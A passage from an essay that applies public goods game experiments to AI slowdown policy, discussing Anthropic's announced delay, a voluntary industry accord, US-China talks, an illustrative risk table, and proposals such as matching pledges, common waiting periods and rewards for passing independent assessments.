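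A company that keeps releasing models while a rival calls for restraint may be free riding, or it may honestly think its safeguards are adequate. Zuckerberg's comments fit the second explanation, since he seems to think each company should decide whether to delay when it finds a problem. Google published a safety report, which Mowshowitz called robust, with the first of its new models, so it contributed to safety in one way without slowing down.

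These releases also could not have been an attempt to exploit Anthropic's delay, because they all came before Amodei announced it. Anthropic had itself released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. How rivals respond to the delay will become clear in 2027, when they can decide whether to use the six weeks to catch up.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as including a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

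The accord resembles a low minimum contribution that everyone accepts, except that nobody can enforce it. Each company decides how much its evaluators may see, so signing requires little of a company and reveals little about how much it cares about risk. The accord can still help, because a company that lets evaluators in can expect its rivals to face some pressure to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both referred to the accord when they announced their programmes.

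### Governments that want different things

Governments disagree, both with one another and internally, about whether to slow AI at all. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. California is using the courts, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human abilities.

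Axios reported that the American government also agreed with China in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These steps do not limit what either country may build, so neither has yet contributed much in the sense of giving something up. They could make later contributions more likely, since governments that learn of each other's accidents have more information for judging the risk and each other's intentions.

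Amodei supports talks with China but wants to keep American controls on exports to it. In a public goods game, such controls would work poorly as punishment, because they apply however careful Chinese developers are and so give them no reason to become more careful. Their purpose is instead to increase the American lead. A country with a larger lead loses less by slowing down, so export controls could make it easier for the United States to be cautious, but they could also make Chinese cooperation harder to obtain.

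### When slowing down makes things worse

Restraint is a contribution only if it reduces the risk for everyone. Anthropic's argument for changing its policy implies that it may not, because a careful developer that pauses could let a careless one take the lead. The table illustrates this with two developers and invented numbers. The chance that each developer reaches a dangerous capability first is multiplied by the risk if it does, and the two results are added to give the overall risk.

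| | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if the careless developer is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| The careful developer slows down a little | 48% | 3% | 20% | 11.8% |
| The careful developer falls far behind | 30% | 3% | 20% | 14.9% |
| Both slow down | 50% | 3% | 12% | 7.5% |

With these numbers, slowing down alone helps only if the careful developer's chance of being first stays above about 44 percent. A short delay alone can therefore help even if a long one would not. But even if the delay did not reduce the careful developer's chance of being first, the overall risk would fall by just one percentage point. A joint slowdown reduces the risk by five points, mostly because the careless developer becomes safer.

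The argument also suits a company that wants to keep developing AI. Any developer can call itself the careful one, and each may then conclude that the world is safer if it stays in front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race towards more powerful AI as well as to improve their safety practices. If so, staying in the race makes other developers move faster, an effect the table leaves out.

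Others reject, for different reasons, the idea that a slowdown is a public good. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because it would delay advances in medicine and other fields. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, was more hostile in comments quoted by Freedom Bunker. He warned that rules for AI would let established companies shut out new competitors, and that nobody would oversee the officials who could stop a model. Someone who holds this view would not see a rival's refusal to slow down as free-riding, because the rival never wanted the good.

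Casar disagrees for the opposite reason and thinks that slowing down is not enough. If a sufficiently advanced system would be uncontrollable however carefully its developers built it, partial contributions only postpone the disaster. Contributions would then have to reach a threshold, and only an agreement that prevented anyone from building such a system would be worth much.

### What a worried developer or government could do

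The experiments give little reason to think that generosity alone will get less concerned players to contribute. The Cologne results and those of Glöckner and colleagues suggest that people respond better to contributions that are especially useful to them or that involve a real sacrifice. A worried developer might therefore do better to pay for safety tools that rivals can use than to slow down quietly, provided the tools don't also speed up the rivals' work. The evidence for this is moderate, since it comes from only a few experiments with students.

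There is strong evidence that many people give more when others do, but only weak evidence that companies will keep a promise to match one another. Because people tend to give a little less than they see others give, a matching pledge should state amounts. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait 30 days before using a new model in research if two named rivals do the same, and 60 days if four do. This would also keep one careless company from cancelling the whole commitment.

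Such pledges need something everyone can measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has changed over time and suggested that the industry use this to help pace its progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A company could still improve its models in ways the score misses, or report its scores selectively, so outside evaluators would have to check them.

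An agreement could take effect once a certain number of developers sign, but it should have such a threshold only where failure to reach it has consequences. Experiments provide moderate support for this approach, though success rates varied widely even under the same refund rule. A worried developer may also find it hard to convince others that it would do nothing until they joined.

**A low minimum is worth accepting if everyone will follow it.** In experiments where members benefited unequally, rules that bound everyone to the lowest proposed contribution did better than voluntary giving. Such a rule fits the present situation well, because a common waiting period would leave competitive positions roughly unchanged. If sceptical companies would accept 30 days but not 90, a worried company may gain more if all of them wait 30 days than if it waits 90 days alone. The experimental support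 is moderate, but it depends on enforcement. Companies would probably need a law, and governments would need a way to inspect one another.

Governments could try rewards before sanctions, for example by offering contracts or access to computing power to developers that pass an independent assessment. In the one direct comparison of rewards and punishment among players with unequal returns from the public good, rewards raised contributions and punishment did not. This evidence is limited, and laboratory rewards are usually worth more to the recipient than they cost the sender, which may not be true of a subsidy.

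The evidence that sanctions work is mixed. They seem most likely to work against conduct that breaks every common standard, such as refusing any outside assessment, and after the parties have agreed on what each should do. Most of the experiments let players punish one another, so they are weak evidence about a regulator with the legal power to block a model. They are more relevant to countries, which have no authority above them and can retaliate.

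Developers and governments should share evidence about accidents. The public goods experiments barely tested this, but OpenAI's largest pauses in 2026 followed incidents in its own systems, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. A developer that doubts the danger may learn more from a detailed account of a rival's accident than from the rival's decision to wait six weeks. The United States and China could start with the new incident channel, which would take few resources.
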